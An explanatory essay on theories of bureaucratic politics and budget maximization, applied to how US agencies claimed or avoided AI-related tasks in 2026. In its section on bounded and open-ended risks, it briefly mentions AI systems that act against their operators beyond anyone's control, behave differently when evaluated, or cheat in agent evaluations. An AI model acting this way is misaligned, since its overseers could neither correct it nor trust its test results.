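# Why Government Agencies Claim or Avoid New Risks: Theories of Bureaucratic Politics and the Case of AI

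## What does it mean for an agency to own a risk?

The executive branch of the United States government works through agencies, meaning departments, bureaus and offices that each have their own tasks, staff and head. A new danger, such as a disease or an unfamiliar technology, rarely fits neatly within one agency's tasks, so it may be that no agency takes it on. The field of bureaucratic politics studies how the interests of agencies and their officials affect whether one does.

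The common view that agencies take whatever they can get fits some cases but not others. Auburn University's *Bureaucratic politics*, a short reference entry, describes every bureau as continually seeking a bigger budget, more staff and wider responsibilities. In 2026, Trump administration officials did fight over who would review the most powerful AI models before their release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But the Agriculture Department once tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The blogger davekasten takes this example from the political scientist James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*.

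An agency's wishes are those of the people in it. Saying that an agency wants a task is shorthand for saying that its head and senior staff want it, although they may disagree with one another.

### The four parts of ownership

An agency fully owns a risk when others expect it to act, the law gives it authority to act, it has the money and staff to do the work, and it is held accountable for failure. These conditions often do not occur together.

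Suppose a new type of home battery starts exploding. Families call the federal Fire Office because they associate it with fires, but the office can only publish advice. The Products Bureau has the legal power to order a recall, but it has only two engineers and no laboratory. The Energy Department has an excellent battery laboratory and a large research budget, but nobody expects it to police what shops sell. After a fatal explosion, a congressional committee summons the Housing Secretary, whose department subsidized the batteries but could neither test nor recall them. Each of these four invented agencies holds one part of ownership, but none of them owns the risk.

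The same thing has happened in recent AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about safety issues at the AI company Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. An unnamed source told Axios that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted Bessent. Companies expected him to deal with such concerns because of his personal standing, although the authority to run tests lay elsewhere.

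Who answers for a risk can also shift gradually. The Commerce Department has a small center for testing AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has had a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, since autumn 2026. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). Formally, the center was still part of Commerce. If one of its tests missed something serious, it would be hard to say whether the Commerce Secretary or the White House office should answer for it.

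### How US agencies receive tasks and money

Authority comes mainly from statutes, the laws that Congress passes. Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, that an agency may perform only the functions for which it has some form of statutory authority. Most agencies work under a patchwork of laws passed at different times for different purposes, so when a new danger appears, an agency's staff may first have to work out whether an existing statute covers it.

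Congress normally gives an agency authority and money in two separate steps. An *authorization* is a law that creates an agency or program and sets out what it may or must do. It can name a sum for later funding, but it provides no money. An *appropriation* is a law that lets the agency spend, usually for one year and for stated purposes.

Different congressional committees handle authorization and appropriation. Authorizing committees, such as the House Science Committee, specialize by subject and write the laws that establish programs. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, these committees also guide the appropriators on how much a program should get. The appropriations committees then write the annual spending acts, and they need not follow the guidance. Saturno notes that Congress may fund an authorized program at a lower level or not at all, even where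 the authorizing law sets a minimum.

The AI center's position in 2026 shows the gap between authorizing money and appropriating it. The center's responsibilities had no statutory basis of their own, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warned that extra funding alone might not give it the authority its job required. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the center into law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, while Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, wanted a higher figure than the bill's (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*), and a separate House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would authorize $300 million over three years. The center could spend these larger sums only if Congress appropriated them.

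The Science Committee's bill also shows that legal authority comes in degrees. The text offered to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the center's director many duties, including evaluating AI systems under voluntary agreements with their developers. It would give the center no power to make or enforce rules, so the center would have a firm mandate to measure risks but could not make a company reduce them. No government body could use information that a company shared under the bill to regulate the company's related activities.

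When Congress gives an agency a duty but not the money to carry it out, the agency generally cannot make up the gap by moving funds that Congress gave it for something else. Yet Saturno points out that a shortage of funds alone does not cancel a statutory duty, so an agency can remain legally responsible for work it cannot afford. Conversely, if Congress appropriates money for a purpose it never authorized, the agency may usually spend it, because the requirement that authorization come first is a rule of the House and Senate, not the Constitution.

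Authorizing committees gained regular influence over agencies as Congress made more programs temporary. Saturno cites an official estimate that, at the end of the Second World War, 95% of programs other than one-time projects had long-term or indefinite authorization. Twenty years later, almost a third of the budget depended on laws that Congress had to renew every year. An agency whose authorization expires soon has reason to care what its committee thinks of a new task.

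Presidents also assign tasks through executive orders. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Among other things, it gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. An executive order can move work to an agency much faster than a statute can, but it cannot provide new funding. The president made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and under House rules an executive order is not a valid authorization for funding unless it derives from a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for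 the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

Orders are also easy to undo. Some of the tasks in the June order resemble tasks in an earlier AI order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. New orders can also follow quickly. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", less than four months after the June one. An agency head who builds a program on an order alone takes the risk that the order will not outlast the president who signed it.

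### Claiming, avoiding and being assigned

An agency *claims* a task when it tries to get it, for instance by asking Congress for the authority or by putting the work into its budget request unprompted. It *avoids* a task when it declines or evades it, perhaps by arguing that someone else should do the work or by trying to hand over a program it already runs. A task is *assigned* when a superior or a law imposes it.

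The Treasury's clearinghouse is an assigned task on the public record. So is leading the "Super Intelligence Force," which President Trump announced in October 2026 with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

An agency chooses whether to claim or avoid a risk, so its choice is evidence of what it wants, whereas an assignment is mainly evidence of what the president or Congress wanted. A list of which agency handles which danger is therefore hard to use to explain agencies' behavior, because it includes both risks they claimed and risks they were assigned. The June order, for example, does not show that the Treasury wanted to take on software vulnerabilities.

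Officials sometimes lobby in private for a task that later appears in a president's order. In that case, the agency has claimed the task, even though it seems to have been assigned. After an order arrives, an agency can put its best people on the work and ask for more money, or leave the work with a junior office until people stop paying attention. How an agency handles an assigned task is therefore often better evidence of what it wants than the assignment itself.

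Silence is the hardest behavior to interpret, because an agency that does nothing visible about a danger is not necessarily avoiding it. Its leaders may lack the statutory authority to act, or have authority but no funds that they may lawfully use. They may be working in secret, as some agencies working on AI are, or someone may have told them to be quiet. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the AI center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. An outsider could interpret that as fading interest, but Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, attributed an earlier halt in the center's public reports on AI models to an instruction from administration officials.

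The lack of a Treasury budget request for the clearinghouse is also weak evidence that the department is neglecting the task. The president's budget ordinarily goes to Congress early in the calendar year, and the order creating the clearinghouse came in June, so a request drawn up on the usual timetable could not have included it. The request for the following year, fiscal 2028, will be better evidence.

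It is reasonable to say that an agency avoided a risk only if it had the authority and money to take it on, or could have gotten them, and turned the task down or tried to pass it on. The food stamp case meets this standard, but many cases of inaction do not.

### Bounded and open-ended risks

The word "risk" also covers very different kinds of work for agencies. A *bounded* risk has a definable task, a recognizable end point and a measure of success that the agency can meet. An *open-ended* risk has no clear limit, no agreed measure of success, and possible losses that no agency can control.

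Testing whether an AI model can find flaws in software is a bounded task. Testers can give the model programs with known weaknesses, count how many it finds, and compare the result with a threshold. The June order set up a similar test. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it. The work recurs because the agencies must maintain the benchmark as models improve, but each test ends in a determination that the agencies can show they made.

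Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop or correct it. An agency could never declare the work of preventing it finished, because every more capable model reopens the question. Success would also be hard to demonstrate, since a year without an incident might mean that prevention worked or only that the danger had not yet arisen. Tests provide limited evidence because a system may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The AI center has itself published research on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Private companies own the computers that these systems run on, some of which are abroad, and the worst outcomes would be far beyond an agency's ability to contain or repair.

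Whether a task is bounded or open-ended depends on how it is framed as well as on the danger behind it. "Prevent cyberattacks that use AI" is as open-ended as preventing loss of control, although flaw-finding tests are one small part of it. Similarly, an agency could take on a bounded part of loss of control, such as checking whether a model shuts down on command in a fixed set of trials. Some tasks fall in between. The Treasury's clearinghouse can count the vulnerabilities it validates and the patches it helps distribute, but there will always be more flawed software.

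The AI center's published remit is near the bounded end. The center's official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to focusing on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control is not listed, though the wording leaves room for other risks. The page does not indicate whether the center's own staff or their superiors set that boundary.

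## How do officials bargain over who takes a new problem?

Much of the theory of bureaucratic politics comes from studying the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), a paper for the research organization RAND, explained the blockade three times, each with a different picture of what a government is. The political scientist Graham Allison turned the paper into an article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

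An analyst using the *rational-policy model* treats a nation as one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. The analyst explains an action by finding a goal that makes it sensible, and would expect a government to give a new danger to whichever agency can handle it best. Allison thought the model was a useful shorthand, but that it obscured the fact that a government is made up of many organizations and officials.

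The *organizational-process model* explains government actions as the output of large organizations following routines. The *bureaucratic-politics model* explains them as the result of bargaining among officials who share power and disagree. Allison compares the three models to guesses about a chess game in which viewers see only the moves. At first, most viewers would assume that a single player is choosing the moves in order to win. After several games, a viewer might suspect that separate departments each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move.

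### Routines and standard scenarios

No president can attend to every side of every problem, so governments divide problems into parts and give them to different organizations. The State Department handles diplomacy, for example, and the Treasury handles economic affairs. Allison calls these *factored problems*. An organization that receives a part also gets considerable freedom to decide what to notice and how to respond. Each part gets expert attention, but a danger that spans several parts may look to each organization like a version of the part it already handles.

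Over time, an organization's staff develop *parochial priorities*: they see their own part of the problem as the important one. Hiring, promotion, outside clients and allies in Congress all encourage this. In the Air Force of the 1960s, promotion depended on years of distinguished service in the Air Force's own work. Officers trained by flying, spent their time with other Air Force officers, and received information mostly about aircraft. Allison argues that these conditions made it predictable that the Air Force would continually seek new manned bombers.

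In this model, *uncertainty avoidance* means that organizations try to arrange their surroundings so that they have less to predict, rather than estimating how likely various future events are and preparing accordingly. For instance, they agree with other agencies on how to split the budget and who is responsible for what. They cannot make such agreements with everyone, least of all an enemy, so they adopt a few *standard scenarios* for what remains uncertain, prepare for those, and devise internal scores to measure how well prepared they are. The standard scenario of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command was combat with enemy aircraft, and it designed planes and trained pilots for that. In Vietnam its pilots were more likely to have to support troops on the ground, but Allison found that this had little effect on the scenario.

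Because of these habits, an organization will probably treat a new risk as a slight variation on its existing work. When a problem does not fit a routine, staff look for a solution close to the symptom and to what they already do. They can choose only from a limited set of rehearsed responses, and their budget usually starts from last year's figure. In the invented case of the exploding home batteries, the Fire Office would publish another safety leaflet and the Energy Department would fund another study of battery chemistry, but neither would start inspecting shops.

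Before Pearl Harbor, for example, US Army intelligence was given a new task and more staff, but it used most of the new staff for work already under way. General George Marshall asked in March 1940 for a new branch to evaluate intelligence, yet at the end of 1941 the organization was still concerned almost entirely with countering subversion.

Something similar happened during the missile crisis itself. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether the Air Force could carry out a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force already had contingency plans for a much larger attack on Cuba, and it produced a plan for as many as 500 sorties against targets that included airports and storage depots. Its planners ruled out the smaller strike because they had classified the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles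 would take six days, and the surgical strike became an option.

Allison's account of uncertainty avoidance suggests why an agency would treat bounded and open-ended risks differently, though he did not draw that distinction himself. An agency can turn a bounded risk into a scenario, rehearse a response and score its performance, but it can't do this with an open-ended risk. Taking on an open-ended risk may also upset the agency's agreements with other agencies.

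### Budget shares and organizational essence

The first Kennedy budget raised the Air Force's funding by about 4 percent but reduced its share of all military spending. According to Allison, the Air Force was furious because of the smaller share. Civilians in the office of the Secretary of Defense could not understand its anger.

A military service's budget can grow while its share of defense spending falls. Suppose a service receives $40 billion of a $100 billion defense budget. The next year it receives $41.6 billion, 4 percent more, but the whole budget grows to $110 billion. The service's share has fallen from 40 percent to about 38 percent, and its rivals have received most of the new money.

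Officials may care about their agency's share of the budget as well as its size. A stable share is one of the agreements that make an organization's surroundings predictable, and a falling share may be a sign that other services are gaining influence. Allison lists a smaller share, and encroachment by other services on the Air Force's tasks, among the things the Air Force consistently tried to prevent. An agency might therefore object to a new national program that brought it some money but brought a rival much more.

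Allison and Halperin (1972) later combined the organizational and bargaining models into one. They wrote that an organization's health depends on "maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities" (quoted in Clayton, *Allison’s Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*). But an agency may have dozens of tasks, and its staff do not value them equally. To address this, Morton Halperin, who had served in the Defense Department, used the idea of an organization's *essence* in his 1974 book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. An organization's essence is its dominant group's view of what its tasks and capabilities should be.

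Halperin expected officials to fight hard for work that belongs to their agency's essence and to be fairly indifferent to other work. In the Air Force, where pilots dominated, combat flying was close to the essence and supporting ground troops was not. This idea improves on the general claim that agencies want more work, because it specifies which work they will want. It also implies that an agency may accept a new task but give it little money and few of its best people.

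An agency's essence can change when different people gain influence. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, describe how environmental analysts joined the Army Corps of Engineers, an organization of civil engineers, and raised questions about water projects that were standard in their own field but alien to the engineers. An agency that hires from a new profession may therefore gain staff who routinely deal with risks that are unfamiliar to their colleagues.

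### Players, stakes and action channels

The bureaucratic-politics model is about the people who run these organizations. Its *players* are officials whose jobs give them a part in a decision, from the president and department heads down to the staff who draft most proposals. Members of Congress, journalists and interest groups can also become players. Each player's *stakes* in the outcome include their view of the national interest, their organization's interests, the programs they favor and their personal ambitions.

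An official's power depends partly on formal authority, expertise and outside backing, and partly on a reputation for getting results. Losing a fight damages that reputation, so Allison concludes that officials must choose issues on which they are likely to succeed. An official may therefore decline to claim a new risk they consider serious if they expect to lose the fight over it.

*Action channels*, which Allison called "circuits" in 1968, are a government's regular procedures for deciding a type of issue. Decisions about buying weapons, for example, go through the annual budget process, while responses to a crisis go through the White House. The channel largely determines who takes part, at what stage, and which department carries out the decision. A new risk may have no established channel, so officials may first argue about which one to use. An agency that is strong in budget negotiations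 would rather treat the risk as a budget question than as a crisis.

The best-known claim in this model is that where you stand depends on where you sit, meaning that an official's job shapes the official's position. Allison's example is the dispute over the B-36, a long-range bomber. Nobody was surprised when Admiral Radford called it "a bad gamble with national security" or when the Air Force Secretary, Stuart Symington, praised its ability to reach distant targets from North America.

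No player has enough power to get everything they want, so the outcome is often one that nobody intended. It may combine parts of several proposals or result from small decisions that officials made separately.

### The dispute over the U-2 flights

The quarrel over who should fly spy planes over Cuba illustrates both models. The U-2, a high-altitude plane, took the best photographs available to US intelligence. *Memorandum from McCone, February 27* records that a flight on August 29, 1962 found eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles under construction in the western half of Cuba. On September 9, a U-2 on loan to the Chinese Nationalists was lost over mainland China. The interagency committee that approved flights met the next day and decided to keep planes away from western Cuba. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) treats the resulting lack of photographs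 as one of the Kennedy administration's great secrets of the crisis.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that the Soviet Union was bringing nuclear missiles into Cuba. He pressed for full flights to resume, but according to *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, he got only one shortened flight over western Cuba (*Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, 2013). The committee approved a flight over western Cuba on October 4, and the plane that photographed the missiles flew on October 14.

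During those ten days, officials disagreed about what kind of job the flight was. State Department officials saw a possible diplomatic disaster and pressed for safer methods, such as drones. The Defense Department argued that if the Cubans might shoot down the plane, its pilot should be an officer in uniform, so the Air Force should take over. The CIA replied that the flight was an intelligence operation and therefore its own, and that its modified U-2s could evade Soviet missiles better than the Air Force's.

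On October 9 the committee approved a flight plan that used an Air Force pilot. Allison reports speculation among intelligence officials that the Air Force then tried flying its own U-2, which lost engine power. A second round of argument ended in a compromise in which Air Force pilots trained to fly the CIA's planes.

Allison concludes that many jobs do not fall neatly within one organization's jurisdiction, and that "vigorous organizations are imperialistic". He adds that the two agencies were also fighting over control of U-2 intelligence in general, so each had reason to worry about the precedent. Both already had U-2s and people who knew how to use them, so the case is good evidence that agencies compete for a bounded task close to their existing work, but weak evidence about tasks for which they have no equipment, trained staff or plans.

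The delay is also weaker evidence of infighting than it first appears. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, attributes only five of the ten days to the agencies' quarrel and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. That count leaves out the second round of argument, but even the first five days included the State Department's objections to the risk. In his organizational analysis, Allison stresses the contest over jurisdiction, but in his bargaining analysis he attributes the delay to the committee's fear of losing a plane.

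### Can the president simply decide?

Krasner objects mainly that the model makes presidents look weaker than they are. A president appoints the heads of agencies, decides whom to listen to, and can move tasks between agencies or create new ones. In the missile crisis, Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose job gave him no claim to a role. Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy would excuse elected leaders for their own choices.

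Bendor and Hammond summarize a 1973 argument by the political scientist Robert Art that senior officials often share the president's outlook, so they may have little to bargain about. For example, all the main participants in the decisions to intervene in Korea and the Dominican Republic came to agree on using force. When advisers disagree, the president can be freer to choose.

Bendor and Hammond add that it is unclear why a president would bargain with people the president can fire. One possible reason is that subordinates have supporters in Congress or elsewhere who can hurt the president. Another is that they know things the president does not. Subordinates don't always have either advantage, so an agency's bargaining power varies by issue.

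Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, partly defends the model. He argues that it applies only when a group makes the decision, no member can settle the matter alone, and the members disagree. The blockade was a poor test by this standard, because Kennedy made the choice himself. Krasner accepts that agencies can set policy when the president is not paying attention. A 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which Bendor and Hammond cite, similarly found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and top aides paid little attention or had no clear preference.

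This matters for new risks because a president is unlikely to take much interest in most of them at first. Agencies may then have considerable freedom to claim or avoid the work. Once a president takes an interest, the choice of agency may depend more on whom the president trusts.

Presidential attention has less effect on how an agency carries out a task. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba. Allison inferred from the position of a ship the Navy boarded that the Navy had not moved the line, although he called his reconstruction somewhat speculative. Krasner found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them.

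### How well do jobs predict positions?

Many officials in the missile crisis took positions that their posts did not predict. Krasner points out that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was among the more cautious advisers, while the military chiefs urged the use of force. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense favored diplomacy and the Secretary of State defended the military. Some advisers, such as former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, held no post that could explain their views.

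Hoyt reports that systematic attempts to find a link between officials' roles and their policy positions had failed, citing Edward Rhodes's 1994 study of the US Navy. Hoyt also relays an objection from Art and from David Welch, who reviewed the theory in 1992, that the model cannot reliably predict an official's position. It allows national, organizational, political and personal interests all to affect that position, but does not specify when the organization's interest will win.

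Allison responded by weakening his claim. In the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, he and Philip Zelikow maintained that an official's job strongly influences their view but does not determine it. The 1968 paper had already claimed reliable prediction only for certain kinds of issue, such as budgets and procurement. Disputes over jurisdiction are more like budget disputes than decisions about war, because the organization's own interests are directly at stake. The maxim may therefore work better for disputes over who takes a new risk than it did for the blockade, though the critics' findings don't settle this.

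Even when officials disagree along departmental lines, they may not be defending territory. Bendor and Hammond note that people with the same goal can argue bitterly about how to reach it. The State Department's resistance to the U-2 flights, for instance, could have come from an honest judgment that the danger outweighed the benefit.

### Do simple rules lead to predictable behavior?

Bendor and Hammond also find a logical gap in the organizational-process model. It moves from the claim that organizations follow simple rules to the claim that their behavior is simple and changes only slightly over time. The second does not follow from the first. They show this with a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

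*x*ₜ₊₁ = *k* × *x*ₜ × (1 − *x*ₜ)

If *k* is 3.7 and *x* starts at 0.4, the next five values are approximately 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The rule is short and has no random element, yet the values change widely from one step to the next. The existence of a routine is therefore not enough to justify predicting small changes, though the example does not show that any real agency behaves this way.

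The model is also hard to apply in practice because agencies have many rules, and several may fit the same situation. Bendor and Hammond compare this to a court, where an observer who knows every precedent may still be unable to predict which one the judge will apply. A new risk makes the problem worse. A product that catches fire could call for a fire-safety routine, a product-recall routine or a research routine, and the model gives no way to predict which the agency will use first.

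Critics of the bureaucratic-politics model object that it includes too much. It allows for jobs, personalities, friendships, past commitments and mistakes, so almost any outcome is consistent with it. It also mostly leaves out hierarchy, although an agency's place in an organization chart affects who settles its disputes. For example, the political scientist Warner Schilling discussed a plan to group US forces into separate commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defense. Under this plan, the Air Force and the Navy would still have disagreed about whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea, but they would have argued under one commander.

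Allison called his account of bargaining tentative and his models partial. The 1999 edition could have repaired the logic, but Hoyt finds that it made minimal conceptual changes.

### What can the models predict about a risk in nobody's routine?

The models are better at predicting what agencies will do about such a risk than which agency will take responsibility for it. Agencies whose work is close to the risk will probably respond with the tools they have and compete for the parts that resemble their current work. The parts that don't resemble any agency's work will go unclaimed the longest.

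The bargaining model gives another reason to expect delay. Senior officials face hundreds of issues and deal first with those that have deadlines. In Allison's account, people who are unsure of their recommendation lose to people who are certain. Someone who warns of an unfamiliar danger often has neither a deadline nor certainty. Junior officials have strong incentives to advocate for their issues, so the warning may circulate for a long time among people too junior to act on it.

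The models are less useful for predicting sudden change. Allison expected dramatic change in an organization only after a major crisis had exposed its failures. Krasner pointed to President Nixon's visit to China as a large policy change that routines could not explain. A president could similarly create an agency for a new risk before any disaster.

The models also don't settle whether an agency will claim or refuse a task outside its routine. The view that vigorous organizations are imperialistic implies that it will claim the task. Halperin's idea of essence implies that it will not care much, and Allison also expected an organization to resist work that conflicts with its existing goals. An analyst who can choose among these ideas after the fact can explain any result. Theories based on officials' desire for larger budgets or for autonomy are meant to make more specific predictions.

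To test the theory fairly, an analyst would have to predict what each agency will claim before any dispute over a new risk begins. The analyst could record what each related agency does every day, which careers lead to its top jobs, and what its dominant group regards as real work, then predict that each agency will claim the part of the risk that best matches that record. If agencies regularly claimed parts that did not match, the theory would be wrong.

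## Do agencies want every task that brings money?

The economist William Niskanen first proposed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that the head of an agency wants the largest budget possible, and he developed the theory in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. If he was right, an agency should claim any new risk that comes with enough money, whatever the work is.

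In 1968, Niskanen contended that a higher salary, power, a good public reputation and an agency that is easy to run, all things officials may want, increase with the budget. He did not assume that officials are greedy, and those who want to serve the public also need money to do it. Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*, lists two exceptions from Niskanen's 1971 book: a bigger budget does not make an agency easier to run or to change. These exceptions matter for new risks because an unfamiliar task often makes an agency harder to run.

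### How the model works

An agency's *sponsor* is whoever funds it, which for a US agency is mainly Congress. The sponsor gives the agency a lump sum for a promised amount of work, rather than paying for each inspection or test. The agency knows its costs much better than the sponsor does, so it can make an all-or-nothing offer. In the basic model, the sponsor accepts as long as the work is worth at least as much as the budget.

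Let *Q* be the agency's output, such as the number of factories it inspects. The largest budget the sponsor would give for that output is:

*B*(*Q*) = *aQ* − *bQ*²

Here *a* is roughly the value of the first inspection to the sponsor, and *b* reflects how quickly further inspections lose value. The lowest possible cost of the work is:

*C*(*Q*) = *cQ* + *dQ*²

Here *c* is roughly the cost of the first inspection, and *d* reflects how quickly further inspections become more expensive. The agency chooses *Q* to maximize *B*, but *B* must at least cover *C*, because the agency has to deliver what it promised.

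Suppose that *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 40 and *d* = 0.5, with all money in thousands of dollars.

| Output | Largest budget | Lowest cost | Budget minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,250 | −750 |

The budget is largest at 50 inspections, but it would not cover their cost. The agency therefore chooses the largest number of inspections its budget can cover, where the budget equals the cost. Setting 100*Q* − *Q*² equal to 40*Q* + 0.5*Q*² gives *Q* = 40.

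The efficient output is only 20 inspections, where one more is worth exactly what it costs (100 − 2*Q* = 40 + *Q*). At 40 inspections, one more would be worth 20 and cost 80. The agency does each inspection as cheaply as possible, so it is not wasting money in the usual sense, but it does twice as many as it should. The first 20 inspections are worth 600 more than they cost, and the agency uses that surplus to pay for the loss on the next 20.

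Niskanen called this the *budget-constrained* region. An agency is in the *demand-constrained* region when the work is cheap or the sponsor values it highly. If *c* falls to 10, the agency can afford 60 inspections, but the sponsor would pay less for 60 than for 50. The agency therefore stops at 50, although the efficient output is 30. Its budget is then 2,500 and its lowest possible cost is 1,750. Niskanen called the difference of 750 "fat", and the agency has no incentive to find out or reveal how cheaply it could do the work.

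### Funded and unfunded tasks

Suppose the president asks the first agency, which does 40 inspections, to monitor a new risk at a cost of 216. If the sponsor adds 216, the agency's total budget rises from 2,400 to 2,616, so the agency accepts.

If the sponsor adds no money, the agency has to pay for the monitoring by doing fewer inspections. It can afford only 36, for which the sponsor would give 2,304. The new task has reduced the agency's budget, so the agency would refuse it if it could. Refusing an unfunded task is therefore not evidence against Niskanen's model. Nor would it be evidence against the model if the Treasury neglected its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which it received in 2026 without new money.

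The model also implies that an agency will accept some tasks that the sponsor only partly funds. Suppose the sponsor offers 102 for the monitoring, less than half its cost. The agency would take the task and cut its inspections to 38. Those inspections would bring in 2,356, and the extra 102 would bring its total budget to 2,458. This assumes that the agency can move money between tasks, which Congress often does not allow.

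Accepting an unfunded task is not clear evidence against the model either, because an agency with 750 of fat could pay for the monitoring without losing any of its budget. The best evidence would be an agency turning down a fully funded task, or trying to give one away, as the Agriculture Department did with food stamps.

Niskanen did not distinguish between bounded and open-ended risks, but his model seems to imply that a budget-maximizing agency should like an open-ended risk at least as much as a bounded one, if the money is there. He expected agencies to promote their work by appealing to a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the country must meet regardless of cost. An open-ended risk suits this appeal because there is no obvious point at which the sponsor can say the agency has done enough. However, the model also assumes that the agency promises a specific output and knows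 what it will cost, and neither is likely with an open-ended risk. Allison's account of uncertainty avoidance suggests instead that agencies prefer bounded risks.

### Sponsors that bargain

Many critics objected that real sponsors do not simply accept or reject what an agency proposes. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* argued that Niskanen's result holds only if the agency can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit of output. Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* found that when the legislature bargains, a budget-maximizing agency does not necessarily produce too much.

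The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal pointed out that the result also depends on what happens if the sponsor says no. Niskanen had assumed that the alternative was no service, but for an existing program it is usually a budget close to last year's. Romer and Rosenthal studied school districts in Oregon and New York. Niskanen (1996) reports in *A Reassessment* that spending per student was about 15 percent higher where the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open. He thought this work was probably the strongest evidence for his general approach.

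For a new risk, the fallback is often nothing, so Niskanen's original assumption may be more realistic for new tasks than for old ones. But Congress can often offer a new task to a different agency. Niskanen thought this competition would make agencies more efficient, and he wanted them to be free to take on each other's work. He also expected agencies to try to prevent competition, so they have a reason besides a falling share of the budget to object when a rival takes on a similar risk.

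### What do officials gain from a larger budget?

The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger raised another objection in 1974. In the budget-constrained region, the agency spends its whole budget on output. That leaves nothing for larger offices, spare staff or an easier workload, so it is unclear why officials would want the larger budget.

Migué and Bélanger proposed that officials instead maximize the *discretionary budget*, the total budget minus the lowest possible cost of the work. In the first example, this surplus is largest at 20 inspections, where the sponsor would give 1,600 for work that could cost 1,000. The output is efficient, but the agency spends 600 more than it needs to. Officials cannot take the money home, so they spend it on things that make their jobs more pleasant, and some of it goes to projects their political overseers want.

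Niskanen accepted much of this. In 1975 he changed the model so that officials' income and benefits depend on both output and the discretionary budget (Weimer, 2013, *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*). In the example, an agency that cares about both would choose between 20 and 40 inspections. At 30, it would have a surplus of 450, which it would try to hide because a sponsor that knew the true cost might offer less the next year.

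In the revised model, agencies are more selective about new risks. An agency that wants only a larger surplus would reject the half-funded monitoring task and gain nothing from a task whose funding just covered its cost. It would want tasks that it can do for much less than the sponsor is willing to pay. This could explain why an agency refuses a funded task, but the explanation is hard to test because outsiders rarely know the least that government work could cost.

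By 1996 Niskanen had concluded that his original model was incomplete and partly wrong, and that economists should replace the total budget in it with the discretionary budget. He had seen more waste in government than the model predicted. He also suspected that his years as a defense analyst had misled him. Military officers can be promoted only within their own service, so they have an unusually strong interest in its growth. Civilian officials who can move to another agency have less reason to enlarge their current one.

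Niskanen treated *zealots*, officials devoted to their agency's work, as a special case. A zealot would cut waste to get more done. He counted himself a zealot for efficiency, and in his experience zealots usually lose.

### Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy made a more basic criticism in his 1991 book *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*. He agreed that officials pursue their own interests but doubted that senior officials gain much from a larger budget.

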